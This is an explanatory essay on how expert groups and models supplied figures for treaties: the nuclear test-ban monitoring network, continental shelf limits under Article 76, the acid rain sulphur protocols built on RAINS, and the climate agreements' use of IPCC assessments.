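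Governments also chose which other technologies to include, and negotiators kept four of the seven they considered. China, supported by Pakistan, wanted satellites, as well as sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion, and opposed the network for detecting low-frequency sound in air. Most delegations thought special satellites would cost too much. Experts on radioactivity recommended 70 to 80 stations, and all the experts except the Chinese wanted the stations to measure the gases that leak from underground explosions. China gave way in the final bargaining, and 40 of the 80 stations got the equipment. The underwater network was cut from sixteen stations to eleven because of cost.

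The designers of these other networks had only two years of expert meetings during the negotiations, compared with the seismologists' twenty years of group work, yet their figures entered the treaty almost as fully. Long preparation was therefore not necessary to get a number into the text, but it mattered more for whether the system worked. Dahlman says that gas detection and low-frequency sound monitoring were both "in their infancy" in 1996, whereas the seismic network was already running. He also credits the Group with providing the model for the other three networks.

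Some station sites resulted from trades. In January 1996, when delegates thought the network was nearly final, Russia demanded four more stations near the nuclear powers' test sites. China objected strongly. The United States arranged a solution that moved one station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. As part of the bargain, Russia dropped its plan to replace many of the radioactivity stations with three aircraft.

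The hardest technical question was who should decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States wanted the data centre to process signals and leave the interpretation to governments. Most other delegations objected that few countries could analyse so much data, so in practice a handful of powerful states would make the judgement. Seismologists could have designed the centre to work either way. Under the compromise, the centre screens out events that standard criteria show to be natural and helps governments that ask, but it does not accuse any state of testing.

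Negotiators argued longest about inspections. The treaty's Executive Council has 51 members. The United States wanted an inspection to need only a simple majority, or 26 votes, and China wanted two thirds, or 34. They settled on 30, halfway between the two. The two countries also disagreed about whether a government could base a request for an inspection on its own intelligence. The final text allows this as long as the information is consistent with international law, a phrase that delegates understood to exclude spying.

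The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The drafters selected the members of the disarmament conference that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear reactors. They used these technical lists for a political purpose, since several governments wanted to make sure that the treaty bound India, Israel and Pakistan. India refused to sign and said the treaty would never enter into force on those terms. Johnson thinks that a more flexible rule was possible but that hardly anyone worked on one until it was too late.

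### Members' accounts and an outside view

Dahlman chaired the Group and Console belonged to it, so both have reason to value its work highly. Console's account also relies partly on an article that Dahlman wrote with three colleagues, so it is not independent of Dahlman's.

Johnson followed the talks from Geneva as a reporter for British campaign and research organisations, and interviewed several of the ambassadors afterwards. She had campaigned for a test ban with Greenpeace and argues that public pressure did much to bring about the treaty. Yet she writes that campaigners were hardly involved in designing the monitoring system, and gives the main role to scientists on national delegations. Because this goes against her general argument, it supports the members' account well.

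She agrees with them that years of preparation helped the scientists succeed, but she also credits Marshall, who explained the cost and political effect of each option to delegations that had few experts. Marshall and some of the others who negotiated this part of the treaty had been in the Group since it began, and an American member, Ralph Alewine, led the talks on the data centre. Their presence helps to explain why the Group's plan survived so well. It also makes the case a poor example of advisers persuading diplomats, because the same people did both jobs. Membership of the Group did not make them neutral. When Alewine offered three options for the centre's reports, he presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest, and other delegates replied that it would cost poorer countries the most.

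The Group had much less influence on when governments negotiated. Its 1978 design was ready while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a test ban, but the talks failed. Serious negotiations began only in 1994. Johnson attributes the timing to the end of the Cold War, pauses in testing by Russia, France and the United States, and an upcoming decision on whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many states linked to a test ban.

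The seismologists also did not settle whether verification was good enough. The American delegation obtained everything it had called essential, but opponents in the US Senate still attacked the monitoring system when they blocked ratification in October 1999.

### Biological weapons: experts without a treaty

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 tried something similar with a worse result. Their treaty has no inspection system, and in 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study how one might work. The group, led by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, met between March 1992 and September 1993 and assessed 21 measures, from reading scientific journals to taking samples inside laboratories. They thought no measure would be enough alone but some combinations could help.

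Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol, again with Tóth as chair. His compromise text relied heavily on declarations and visits to laboratories, both of which the VEREX experts had studied. In July 2001 the US government said that no amount of redrafting would make the text acceptable, and the talks collapsed without producing a treaty.

One explanation is that a ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion leaves traces that few other events produce. The biological convention allows research on dangerous microbes for medicine and defence, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge what people intended. VEREX also had only eighteen months and never ran a worldwide trial like those of the seismologists.

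American politics could also explain why the test-ban treaty was completed and the biological protocol was not. Johnson lists the protocol among several agreements that stalled as the United States turned against multilateral arms control. The same administration opposed the test ban, but negotiators had finished that treaty in 1996, when the White House still supported it. The biological protocol might have done better if it had been ready by then, so its failure doesn't show how much the test ban's longer scientific preparation helped.

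### The treaty since 1996 and plans for a new group

As of December 2026, the test-ban treaty is still not in force. At the end of 2008, nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so. Indonesia ratified it in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number back to nine. The other eight were China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States.

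The monitoring system works anyway, because the states that signed the treaty pay for a preparatory commission to run it. When North Korea tested a small device in 2006, twenty stations detected it, although the network was only about 60 percent complete. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so the Executive Council and its 30-vote rule exist only in the treaty's text. The formal procedures for changing the list of stations cannot be used until then either. Dahlman warns that this kind of fixed system can become outdated, since universities and research institutes have built many more seismic stations of the same quality. In a given area, all these stations together can detect far more than the treaty's network alone.

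He would like scientists to prepare for nuclear disarmament as the Group prepared for the test ban. In 2013 he proposed an International Scientific Network, open to researchers from every country, to study problems such as tracking nuclear material and confirming that a state has dismantled a warhead. He acknowledged that the network had no obvious political body to report to. The Group had reported to a disarmament conference that could eventually use its work, but no single body negotiates the abolition of nuclear weapons.

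Others have tried parts of the idea. Britain and Norway have worked together on ways to verify the dismantling of warheads, and the UN General Assembly has set up two groups of governmental experts on disarmament verification. The second, which reported in 2023, discussed creating a standing group of scientific and technical experts. Such a group would find it harder to share data than the seismologists did. Countries can exchange recordings of earthquakes without revealing much, but measurements of a warhead may reveal how to build one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states build nuclear weapons. British and Norwegian researchers have therefore worked on "information barriers", equipment that confirms whether an object is a warhead without showing inspectors the measurements.

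## The continental shelf: comparing two geologists' formulas with the treaty

Article 76 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in December 1982, sets the outer edge of a country's seabed. Inside this limit, only the coastal state may exploit the oil, gas and minerals. Beyond it lies the international seabed, whose resources are the "common heritage of mankind". The seismologists who designed the test-ban network worked as an official group for twenty years, but the rule for the seabed's outer edge owes more to two individual geologists. One was an American who advised an oil company, and the other was an Irishman whose government stood to gain a lot of seabed.

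### Shelf, slope and rise

A continent extends under the sea, first as a shallow platform called the continental shelf, which runs from the shore to a depth of about 130 metres. Ross and Emery (1983) give its average width as about 75 kilometres, and Morin, in *Jurisdiction Beyond 200 Miles*, gives a range of two to more than 600 miles. At the edge of the shelf, the seabed steepens into the continental slope. This descent levels off at the foot of the slope, often two or three kilometres down. In some places, according to *The Continental Shelf*, an apron of sediment called the continental rise then slopes gently to the deep ocean floor. The shelf, slope and rise together make up the continental margin.

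Unlike geologists, lawyers use "continental shelf" to mean all the seabed that a coastal state may exploit. The legal shelf also includes the slope and the rise, according to a United Nations (2000) press release.

### Why the 1958 limit kept moving

The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave each coastal state the seabed "adjacent" to its coast to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the water's depth allowed exploitation. The drafters expected drilling to pass 200 metres soon and did not want the treaty to become outdated. But this meant the boundary moved whenever technology improved, and the treaty did not specify whose technology counted.

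Offshore oil technology was improving fast. The National Petroleum Council's *Petroleum Resources Under the Ocean Floor* (1969), a report by the American oil industry's official advisory body, noted that the deepest fixed platform stood in 104 metres of water. Companies had already drilled exploratory wells in 396 metres, and the Council thought they could probably produce oil at 1,200 to 1,800 metres within ten years.

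Only the word "adjacent" limited claims, and nobody had defined it. According to the minutes of a 1956 drafting meeting, F. V. García-Amador, who proposed the exploitability clause, assured colleagues that adjacent areas ended no more than 25 miles from the coast. In March 1969 he wrote to an oil executive that the note-taker had misunderstood him. Oude Elferink (2006), in *Article 76 of the LOSC on the Definition of the Continental Shelf*, finds that only a few authors ever read the clause as dividing the whole ocean floor among coastal states. He also doubts that the clause covered the whole continental margin.

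In 1969, the International Court of Justice called the shelf a "natural prolongation" of a state's land territory. The case concerned boundaries between neighbours in the shallow North Sea, but countries with wide continental margins soon quoted the phrase to support claims extending to the margin's outer edge.

### Hedberg's zone and Gardiner's ratio

Hollis Hedberg, a geology professor at Princeton and exploration adviser to Gulf Oil, chaired the technical subcommittee behind the National Petroleum Council's report. He presented his own plan at a conference in June 1969, and it appeared in the Law of the Sea Institute's *The Law of the Sea* (1970). Hedberg divided the Earth's surface into high blocks, on which people live, and deep basins. He proposed that national rights end roughly where the high blocks end, at the foot of the slope. He considered this the edge of the continent, rather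 than the edge of the physical shelf.

Hedberg knew that the foot of the slope was often too blurred to be a border, so he wanted to use it only as a guide. An international technical commission would choose the width of a zone seaward of the foot, and each country would draw its border inside that zone, using straight lines between points of fixed latitude and longitude. In 1969 he suggested a zone 300 kilometres wide, "or some such figure". *Hydrographic and Geologic Concerns of Implementing Article 76* (Kerr and Keen, 1985) gives his minimum width as 100 kilometres.

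Piers Gardiner, the geologist behind the Irish proposal, based his formula on sediment. On many coasts a wedge of sediment extends well past the foot of the slope and thins out towards the deep ocean. Gardiner argued that this wedge was also part of the land's natural prolongation. The wedge has no sharp end, so a cutoff had to be chosen. Others had suggested various fixed thicknesses, but Gardiner proposed a ratio. The limit would run through the outermost points where the sediment's thickness is at least 1 percent of the distance back to the foot of the slope.

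The ratio suited governments interested in oil, because it places the limit further out where the sediment is thicker. The National Petroleum Council's report had described the sediment of the slopes and rises as promising for petroleum, and the sediment of most deep basins as thin and poor.

### How the two rules entered the draft

The conference's first draft, produced in 1975, gave coastal states rights as far as the outer edge of the continental margin but didn't define that edge. By the following year, the committee in charge had made the definition a priority, according to a United Nations report on its work.

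In June 1977 the committee asked the UN Secretariat to map the competing limits and calculate the difference in area between them. The United Nations record of that meeting lists four lines to draw: 200 nautical miles from land, the 500-metre depth contour, the outer edge of the margin, and the Irish formula. The United Nations' resulting *Preliminary study illustrating various formulae for the definition of the continental shelf* (1978) appeared the following April and allowed delegates to compare how much seabed each rule would give coastal states. The comparison could only be rough, since maps of some oceans were based on very few soundings. Kerr and Keen report that a working group from two international ocean-science and charting bodies warned the conference how hard it was to draw the foot of the slope on a world map.

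Ireland's 1978 amendment, which Morin reprints, contains Gardiner's ratio and a second rule, a line up to 60 nautical miles beyond the foot of the slope. (A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, and all the miles below are nautical.) Lawyers call the second rule the Hedberg formula. The conference put both rules into its draft treaty in 1979, and their wording hardly changed afterwards.

| | Hedberg's plan, 1969 | Irish text, 1978 | Article 76, 1982 |
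|---|---|---|---|
| Foot of the slope | Approximate guide | Exact starting point | Exact starting point |
| Distance beyond it | A zone of perhaps 300 km, with the width left to experts | Up to 60 miles, or as far as the 1 percent ratio holds | As in the Irish text |
| Drawing the border | Straight lines between fixed coordinates | The same, with no line longer than 60 miles | As in the Irish text |
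| 200 miles for every coast | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outer cap | Edge of the zone | None | 350 miles, or 100 miles beyond the 2,500-metre contour |

The textual evidence linking the Irish text to the treaty is about as strong as such evidence can be. The evidence for Hedberg's influence is weaker. The treaty's straight lines and fixed coordinates match his plan, but an American government commission had also recommended fixed coordinates by 1969. The treaty's distance of 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres) is close to the minimum that Kerr and Keen attribute to him. But the treaty measures this distance from an exact point at the base of the slope, the "point of maximum change in the gradient", unless there is evidence to the contrary. Hedberg had designed his zone because he thought the base of the slope was too indistinct to locate that exactly.

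### A worked example

Suppose the foot of the slope lies 180 miles from the baseline, which is normally the low-water line along the coast. Under Hedberg's rule, the limit is 180 + 60 = 240 miles.

Gardiner's rule may extend the country's shelf further. A point 260 miles out is 80 miles beyond the foot, so the sediment there must be at least 0.8 miles (about 1.5 kilometres) thick. For the shelf to reach 350 miles, the sediment at that distance must be at least 1.7 miles (3.1 kilometres) thick. The two rules give the same limit if the sediment thins to 0.6 miles (1.1 kilometres) at the 240-mile point. A country can use whichever rule takes it further on each stretch of coast.

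Both rules depend on finding the foot of the slope. If surveyors place it 10 miles closer to land, Hedberg's limit moves in to 230 miles, and the sediment thickness needed at 260 miles rises to 0.9 miles. Kerr and Keen tried the treaty's test on eleven profiles of the seabed off eastern Canada and could not locate the foot unambiguously. In most profiles the slope flattened gradually, and in four the bottom rose again before dropping further. Monahan calls the foot of the slope "elusive" and says it may not exist in some places.

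Sediment thickness is also a problem because the ratio is one to a hundred. Where the layer is evenly thick, a 100-metre error in measuring it moves the limit by 10 kilometres. Gardiner responded to such worries by arguing that seismic surveys, which record sound waves returning from the rock below, could measure the thickness well, and that drilling had confirmed this. Kerr and Keen answered that oil companies had rarely surveyed so far out and that the rock under the sediment is often rough. Their doubts are more convincing because both men worked for Canadian government science agencies, and Canada stood to gain from Article 76.

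Helmut Tuerk, a former delegate, remembers Gardiner repeatedly trying to persuade him and others that the formula would be easy to apply. In *Questions Relating to the Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* (2021), Tuerk writes that applying Article 76 has often been complicated and costly, and may take many years in some cases.

### What the diplomats added

The treaty's largest addition, which had nothing to do with geology, gives every coastal state at least 200 miles of seabed, even where the physical shelf is only a few miles wide, unless a neighbour is too close. Many governments had already declared or supported 200-mile zones, and most delegations backed the idea from the start of the conference.

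The caps limit the countries with the widest margins. Whatever the two formulas allow, the border must stay within 350 miles of the baseline or within 100 miles of the 2,500-metre depth contour, and the country may choose the more generous cap. In the example, if that contour lies 170 miles out, the second cap would be 270 miles, so the country would use the 350-mile cap. On a broad underwater plateau, the contour might lie 300 miles out, and the second cap would then be 400 miles.

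The American commission that recommended fixed coordinates had already proposed the 2,500-metre contour in 1969 as the edge of an intermediate zone, because 2,500 metres was the average depth of the foot of the slope worldwide. Hedberg's subcommittee rejected that contour as a boundary in the National Petroleum Council's report, because it falls halfway up the slope in some places and seaward of the foot in others. Whether or not the negotiators took the figure from the commission, it had a scientific origin.

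Underwater ridges needed separate rules because a country whose land sits on a long ridge could try to extend its claim along the ridge far out to sea. In 1980 negotiators excluded the deep ocean floor "with its oceanic ridges" from the margin. Under another paragraph, only the 350-mile cap is available on "submarine ridges". This restriction does not apply to a third category, "submarine elevations" that are natural components of the margin, such as plateaux and banks. The article defines none of the three terms, although a country's claim to a large area may depend on which category a feature belongs to.

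Sri Lanka had the opposite problem, because the ordinary formulas would have cut off more than half of its margin. Its physical shelf is narrow, but rivers have deposited very thick sediment in the Bay of Bengal. A statement annexed to the conference's Final Act lets states in the southern part of the bay draw their limit through points where the sediment is at least one kilometre thick, however far these are from the foot of the slope. Under Gardiner's ratio, sediment one kilometre thick qualifies only within 54 miles of the foot of the slope.

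Article 82 also requires countries with wide margins to share part of the proceeds from any oil or minerals they extract beyond 200 miles with other parties, through the International Seabed Authority. They owe nothing for the first five years of production at a site and 1 percent in the sixth, after which the rate rises by one point a year to 7 percent.

### Geology and the broad-margin states

Thirteen countries, including Argentina, Australia, Canada, India, Ireland and the United Kingdom, worked together at the conference to secure rights to the whole continental margin. They said they already had these rights under the 1958 convention, the 1969 judgment and their own practice of issuing oil permits. Oude Elferink thinks the law probably didn't extend their rights that far. If he is right, Article 76 gave them new rights and did not merely confirm existing ones.

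Their opponents wanted a flat 200-mile limit so that the international seabed would still contain resources worth sharing. Jamaica's delegate calculated that if claims extended to the outer edge of the continental margin, only 7 percent of offshore resources would be left for the common heritage. Tuerk cites an estimate that coastal states' rights over the margin reduced the international area by about 30 million square kilometres.

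Hedberg had good geological grounds for using the slope, which is the clearest surface sign of the change from continental to oceanic crust. But the geology does not show that a country should own everything on its side of that change, and his subcommittee's report based its case for such ownership partly on America's need for oil. Louis Henkin, a law professor who spoke after Hedberg in 1969, accused the Council of quoting the history of the 1958 convention selectively. By Henkin's figures, the Council's reading would give coastal states a quarter of the world's seabed, more than triple the area within the 200-metre line.

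The numbers had even less basis in geology. Hedberg said in 1969 that governments could, if they wished, make his zone wide enough to accommodate the large claims of some Latin American countries. No natural feature lies 60 miles beyond the foot of the slope, and sediment does not change character when its thickness falls to 1 percent of the distance from the foot of the slope. The geologists decided what to measure, but those who chose the constants were in effect deciding how much seabed coastal states would gain. The work was divided in a similar way for the ozone treaty, where scientists supplied the weight for each chemical and governments bargained over the size of the cut.

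Hedberg disliked the result. In 1979 he complained in *Science* that the Irish formula combined two uncertain measurements, the thickness of the sediment and the position of the foot. A year later he called the conference's text "a complicated hodgepodge and travesty" and said that the United States should never agree to it. He still preferred his single rule for all coasts, although he acknowledged that the conference had adopted much of it. His opposition looks principled, since someone who only wanted seabed for coastal states would have found plenty to like in the text. But he also thought the text was unfair to the United States, so his scientific objections and his country's interests both gave him reason to oppose it.

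Gardiner's case is harder to judge because Ireland gained from his formula, and nobody can tell from his advocacy whether he would have backed a rule that gave Ireland less seabed. The two men hardly amount to an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they disagreed about a basic test of validity. Unlike Hedberg, Gardiner thought surveyors could locate the foot of the slope accurately on wide margins.

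### Scientists applying a legal text

Hedberg had wanted an international body of experts to set the width of the zone and check each country's border. Governments set the distances themselves but kept the expert checks. A country that claims seabed beyond 200 miles must submit its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, which makes recommendations. Limits that the country sets on the basis of these recommendations are "final and binding". If the country disagrees with the recommendations, it must make a new or revised submission.

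The parties elect the Commission's 21 members from among their own nationals to serve in a personal capacity. According to a United Nations note on the election, all must be experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography. None has to be a lawyer, but they must interpret Article 76 to apply it. The Commission therefore wrote guidelines on what the article's terms mean and what evidence it will accept, and adopted them in May 1999. According to the United Nations, twelve drafting groups prepared the outline and did most of the writing between sessions in 1998.

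According to the guidelines, the convention sometimes uses scientific terms in ways that depart from accepted scientific definitions. Antunes and Pimentel show in *Reflecting on the Legal-Technical Interface of Article 76 of the LOSC* that the legal edge of the margin coincides with the geological edge only by chance. The legal edge can leave part of the continental rise outside national control, or bring in seabed that geologists would call deep ocean floor.

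Antunes and Pimentel also disagree with Robert Smith and George Taft about how the article's paragraphs fit together. Smith and Taft think the general definition of the margin, which excludes the deep ocean floor, limits the later rules. Antunes and Pimentel reply that this could make the formulas ineffective, and that all the paragraphs must be read together. Pimentel was a member of the Commission, so he was partly defending its reading.

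Russia made the first submission in December 2001. It claimed a large part of the central Arctic on the theory that two underwater ridges, the Lomonosov and the Alpha-Mendeleev, are natural prolongations of its land. In 2002 the Commission told it to submit a revised claim (Oude Elferink, 2008, *The outer limits of the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles*). Russia collected more data, resubmitted in 2015, and received recommendations in February 2023, 21 years after its first submission. The recommendations accepted most of what Russia wanted, but the case is still fairly good evidence that the Commission can make even a powerful state do more science.

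Other countries have waited in a long queue. Each state has ten years from joining the convention to make its submission. For most of the early members this deadline fell in May 2009, and dozens of submissions arrived at about that time. By 2023 the Commission had received more than eighty and had finished with fewer than half. Members serve five-year terms, so several groups of scientists may work on one submission. Those in office in 2026 will stay until June 2028. A country keeps its rights while it waits, because they don't depend on having a precise line, but uncertainty about the line makes them harder to use.

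The Commission also has no power to settle boundaries between neighbours. It deferred the submissions of Myanmar and Bangladesh because the two disputed their boundary in the Bay of Bengal. If the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had waited for the Commission in turn, neither body would have acted. Instead, the Tribunal drew the boundary beyond 200 miles in March 2012.

In 2023 the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's claim to seabed within 200 miles of Colombia's coast. It held that a country cannot extend its shelf into another country's 200-mile zone, whatever the geology, so it did not need to examine the scientific evidence. The United States has never joined the convention, but in December 2023 it announced the outer limits of its own shelf, using the formulas that Hedberg had urged it to refuse.

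## Acid rain and climate: when models and assessments supplied treaty numbers

The seabed treaty applies the same formulas to almost every coast. Acid rain negotiators went further and used a computer model to calculate a separate limit for each country. Climate negotiators had much more research to draw on. They used it for a way to add up different gases, support for a temperature goal and the idea of balancing emissions with removals, but not for national limits.

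### From flat cuts to critical loads

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which the wind can carry across several borders before it comes down as acid rain or dust. A 1979 framework convention covers the problem in Europe and North America. Its first sulphur protocol, signed in Helsinki in 1985, required every party to cut its emissions to 30 percent below their 1980 level by 1993. According to Wettestad's *Acid Lessons* (1996), Britain, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23 percent of Europe's sulphur emissions, refused to sign.

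An equal cut does not account for where the sulphur lands. Soils formed from limestone neutralise acid better than soils on granite. In the 1980s, Nordic scientists and officials promoted basing cuts on the critical load, which is roughly the most acid deposition an ecosystem can take without lasting damage. Experts at a workshop in Skokloster, Sweden, agreed on a formal definition in March 1988. The second sulphur protocol, the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994), signed in Oslo, repeats that definition almost word for word. It defines a critical load as an estimate of the exposure below which significant harm to specified sensitive parts of the environment does not occur, "according to present knowledge".

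### How RAINS produced national ceilings

The convention's governing body chose a model called RAINS for most of the calculations. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had begun building it in 1983. Scientific organisations from both sides of the Iron Curtain funded the institute, so neither side could dismiss the results as the other's propaganda. Teams in London and Stockholm ran two other models as a check.

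The calculation had five steps:

1. **Map the critical loads.** National centres estimated critical loads for forests, lakes and other ecosystems. The modellers divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres across and gave each square one value, low enough to protect 95 percent of its ecosystem area. They left out the most sensitive 5 percent because the estimates were uncertain.
2. **Trace the sulphur.** A monitoring programme under the convention calculated how much of each country's emissions fell in each square.
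3. **Estimate costs.** For each country, the modellers worked out what successive cuts would cost.
4. **Set a target.** No available measures could bring every square down to its critical load, so negotiators settled on closing 60 percent of the gap. If *D* is a square's deposition in 1990 and *L* its critical load, the target is *D* − 0.6 × (*D* − *L*).
5. **Find the cheapest solution.** The computer searched for the set of national emissions that met the target in every square at the lowest total cost.

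Suppose a square received 20,000 tonnes of sulphur in 1990 and has a critical load of 5,000. The target is 11,000 tonnes, so deposition must fall by 9,000. Countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes, and the square receives 12 percent of A's emissions and 8 percent of B's. Removing a tonne of emissions costs $1,000 in A and $500 in B. If both countries cut emissions by 45 percent, they meet the target for $67.5 million. But keeping a tonne out of the square costs about $8,300 in A and only $6,250 in B, so B should cut first. If B can remove at most 90 percent of its emissions, the cheapest way to meet the target is for B to cut 90 percent and A 15 percent, which costs $60 million.

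This solution saves money overall, but B pays three quarters of the cost. Governments were aware of this problem, and Article 6 of the protocol encourages research on models that take account of "an equitable distribution of abatement costs".

Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, write that negotiators were at first set on a uniform 60 percent cut in emissions, and that targeted cuts saved several billion euros a year compared with that plan. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. They chose one in which sulphur would exceed critical loads in 7 percent of ecosystems, down from 30 percent in 1990. That scenario, with "minor alterations", became the basis of the protocol. Hordijk and Amann both led the work on RAINS, so they have a stake in this account, but the treaty's text supports much of it.

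### The calculated figures beside the accepted ones

Governments gave up the flat rate and set ceilings in the protocol's Annex II that differ greatly between countries. Germany accepted a cut of 83 percent from its 1980 level by 2000, Sweden 80 percent, Poland 37 percent and Spain 35 percent. Greece and Portugal could emit more than they had in 1980.

Most countries accepted the figures from the 60 percent scenario, but some wanted more time. The scenario implied a cut of close to 80 percent for Britain by 2000. Britain agreed to cut at least 50 percent by 2000 and 80 percent by 2010, with a 70 percent step in between, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard 1996). Article 8 provides for such shortfalls by requiring a party whose ceiling does not match its calculated share to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations".

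The next protocol, signed in Gothenburg in 1999, allows a closer comparison. It covered four pollutants, and negotiators again used RAINS. UNECE (1999), the UN commission that hosts the convention, recorded that this time they adopted one scenario as a guide, on the understanding that its ceilings were not binding. The European Commission was using the same model, with similar assumptions, to propose limits for EU members, so its proposal shows roughly what limits the model produced for each country.

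| Sulphur dioxide in 2010, thousand tonnes | Commission proposal based on RAINS, 1999 | Gothenburg ceiling, 1999 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 50 | 50 | None |
| Sweden | 67 | 67 | None |
| Spain | 746 | 774 | 4% higher |
| Germany | 463 | 550 | 19% higher |
| United Kingdom | 497 | 625 | 26% higher |
| France | 218 | 400 | 83% higher |
| Italy | 566 | 500 | 12% lower |

A match between a country's ceiling and the model's figure proves little if the country expected to reach that figure anyway, as Sweden did. France's ceiling is more revealing, because the French government would not promise cuts that were cheap by the model's estimate.

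The same doubt applies to Oslo. Wettestad reports that Germany had fitted most of its coal-fired power stations with sulphur-removing equipment by 1988, and that Britain promised the European Community that year to cut sulphur from existing large plants by 60 percent by 2003. In the early 1980s the British government had cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, but in May 1994 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain had played a leading part in developing critical loads (Hansard 1994). Scientific persuasion could explain the change, but so could cheap natural gas, which was replacing coal in British power stations.

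Economists have tested whether the Oslo protocol changed emissions. *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction* (Finus and Tjotta, 2003) compared the protocol's targets with what each country would have done out of self-interest and with what would have been best for Europe as a whole, and concluded that the protocol was not a major advance. *Do collective actions clear common air* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) compared countries that ratified with countries that didn't, using data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. It found no significant effect from either the Helsinki or the Oslo protocol. The data end too early to test Oslo fully, because several of its ceilings applied only from 2005 or 2010. Still, the results suggest that RAINS had more influence on how the treaty divided the cuts than on how much sulphur Europe emitted.

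RAINS also appears in the clauses on revision. Article 5 requires the parties to have the "internationally optimized allocations" recalculated regularly. Few treaties include a type of computer model in their review procedure.

### How the climate panel works

Climate negotiators had no model like RAINS that could assign each country a share of the emission cuts. Their main scientific source is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up in 1988. It reviews existing studies rather than doing its own research, and every five to eight years it publishes an assessment in three volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions.

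Governments approve each volume's outline and nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments selects the authors. The authors write the chapters and revise them after two rounds of outside review, with governments joining the second. They also write a summary for policymakers of perhaps 30 pages. Delegates then meet the authors for about a week and approve this summary line by line, by consensus. Authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters. Delegates give the chapters, which often total more than a thousand pages, only a general "acceptance", so they don't edit them.

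The panel's reports are supposed to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may write that a certain level of warming would kill most coral reefs, or estimate how much a certain carbon tax would cut emissions, but they may not recommend the tax or say what level of warming governments should accept. Designers of recent expert panels on artificial intelligence have borrowed parts of this system.

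### Adding up gases in the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited six greenhouse gases together, so negotiators needed an exchange rate between them. They took it from the panel. The global warming potential of a gas is the heat that one kilogram traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that one kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. If *F*(*t*) is the extra heating *t* years after release, then over a period of *H* years:

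GWP = ∫₀ᴴ *F*gas(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫₀ᴴ *F*CO₂(*t*) d*t*

Global warming potentials closely resemble the ozone-depleting potentials in the Montreal Protocol, but the choice of period matters far more for them. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas but breaks down in about a decade, so its potential falls over longer periods. In its 1995 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave methane a potential of 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 6.5 over 500 years. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane would have a total of 156 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent using the 20-year value, 121 million using the 100-year value and 106.5 million using the 500-year value.

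Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol requires countries to compare greenhouse gases using the global warming potentials "accepted by" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and agreed by the parties. The IPCC had introduced these potentials in 1990 as a simple way to illustrate how hard it is to compare gases, and it listed values for 20, 100 and 500 years side by side. A decision adopted with the treaty chose the 100-year values, although nothing in atmospheric physics favours that period.

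Article 5 also lets the parties update the values, but only for later commitment periods. Methane's value rose from 21 to 25 for Kyoto's second period, and countries reporting under the Paris Agreement use 28.

Governments set the national targets by bargaining, and no assessment had recommended any of them. The targets ranged from an 8 percent cut for the European Union to a 10 percent increase for Iceland.

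### The 1.5 °C and 2 °C goals

The economist William Nordhaus mentioned the figure of 2 °C in the 1970s, and EU environment ministers adopted it as a goal for limiting warming in 1996. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change never proposed it as a limit. In 2010 the parties to the climate convention agreed to hold warming below 2 °C. Small island states wanted 1.5 °C, so as a compromise the parties ordered a review of whether 2 °C was strict enough.

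The review included a "structured expert dialogue" between 2013 and 2015, in which government delegates questioned more than 70 experts, many of them IPCC authors. Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss ecologist, and Zou Ji, a Chinese economist, led the dialogue. In their final report, they wrote that governments should stop treating 2 °C as a guardrail that guaranteed safety and see it as a "defence line", and that less warming would be preferable. They added that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust.

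Article 2 of the Paris Agreement has the same structure. It commits the parties to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C, and adds that the lower figure would significantly reduce risks. The dialogue's report came out seven months before the Paris conference, so it plausibly influenced the text, but it was not the only influence. Small islands had campaigned for 1.5 °C since before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, and by the end of 2015 more than 100 countries supported them. Saudi Arabia resisted giving the dialogue's conclusions any formal weight, and the parties did little more than take note of its report. The experts probably strengthened a coalition that already existed, as Sebenius's bargaining theory would predict.

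Governments put the 1.5 °C figure in the 2015 Paris Agreement before they had a full assessment of it. The Paris conference invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to write a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, which appeared in 2018.

### "Balance" in Article 4

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement aims for a "balance" between human-caused emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century. The scientific basis for this goal includes several papers published in 2009, which showed that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, so temperatures will keep rising until net emissions reach about zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change included this finding in its 2013 summary, two years before the agreement was adopted.

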